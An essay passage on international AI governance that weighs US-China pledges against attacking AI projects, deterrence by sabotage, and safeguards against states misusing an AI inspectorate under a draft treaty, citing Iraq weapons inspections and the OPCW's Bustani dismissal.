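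In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a strike, and recommends making society and data centres harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. Mazarr suggests dispersing and concealing data centres to protect them, but this would make them harder for inspectors to find.

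Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the temptation to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone approves of it, but the critics are right that a guess based on espionage is a terrible reason to attack. A threat would be safer if it followed a refused inspection, which both sides can see, or concerned something visible, such as the concentration of chips in data centres, as MIRI proposes. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore makes more sense as a last resort to back up an inspection agreement than as a substitute for one.

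### When the inspectorate is the danger

Governments have misused inspectorates before. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. After this became public in 1999, the inspectorate lost what remained of its credibility, and the UN replaced it. In 2002, the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

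An AI inspectorate would be tempting to misuse because its staff would know where the world's chips are and might handle the most valuable models. A powerful state could use the inspectorate to steal technology, choose military targets or hold back competitors. The leading powers could also exempt themselves, much as the five recognised nuclear powers accept far fewer inspections than other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

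As safeguards, the draft treaty requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raises the limit. The council can recall the inspectorate's head by a two-thirds vote, and it reviews every act of sabotage or force afterward.

Some of these safeguards could also help a violator. A state could reject one inspector after another until the evidence was gone, so it should have to choose inspectors from a standing list and be allowed only a few refusals. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, which was within its rights. The draft also requires two thirds of the council to be present for a vote. Six of the 15 members could therefore block an inspection by staying away, although none has a veto.

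The power to recall the inspectorate's head needs limits too, as Bustani's case shows. The council should have to give reasons for a dismissal, and an independent tribunal should be able to suspend it before it takes effect. The inspectorate should publish how often it visits each country and why, leaving out technical secrets. If the United States and China received few visits while their smaller competitors received many, other members would have good reason to suspect that the inspectorate was protecting the two countries' lead.
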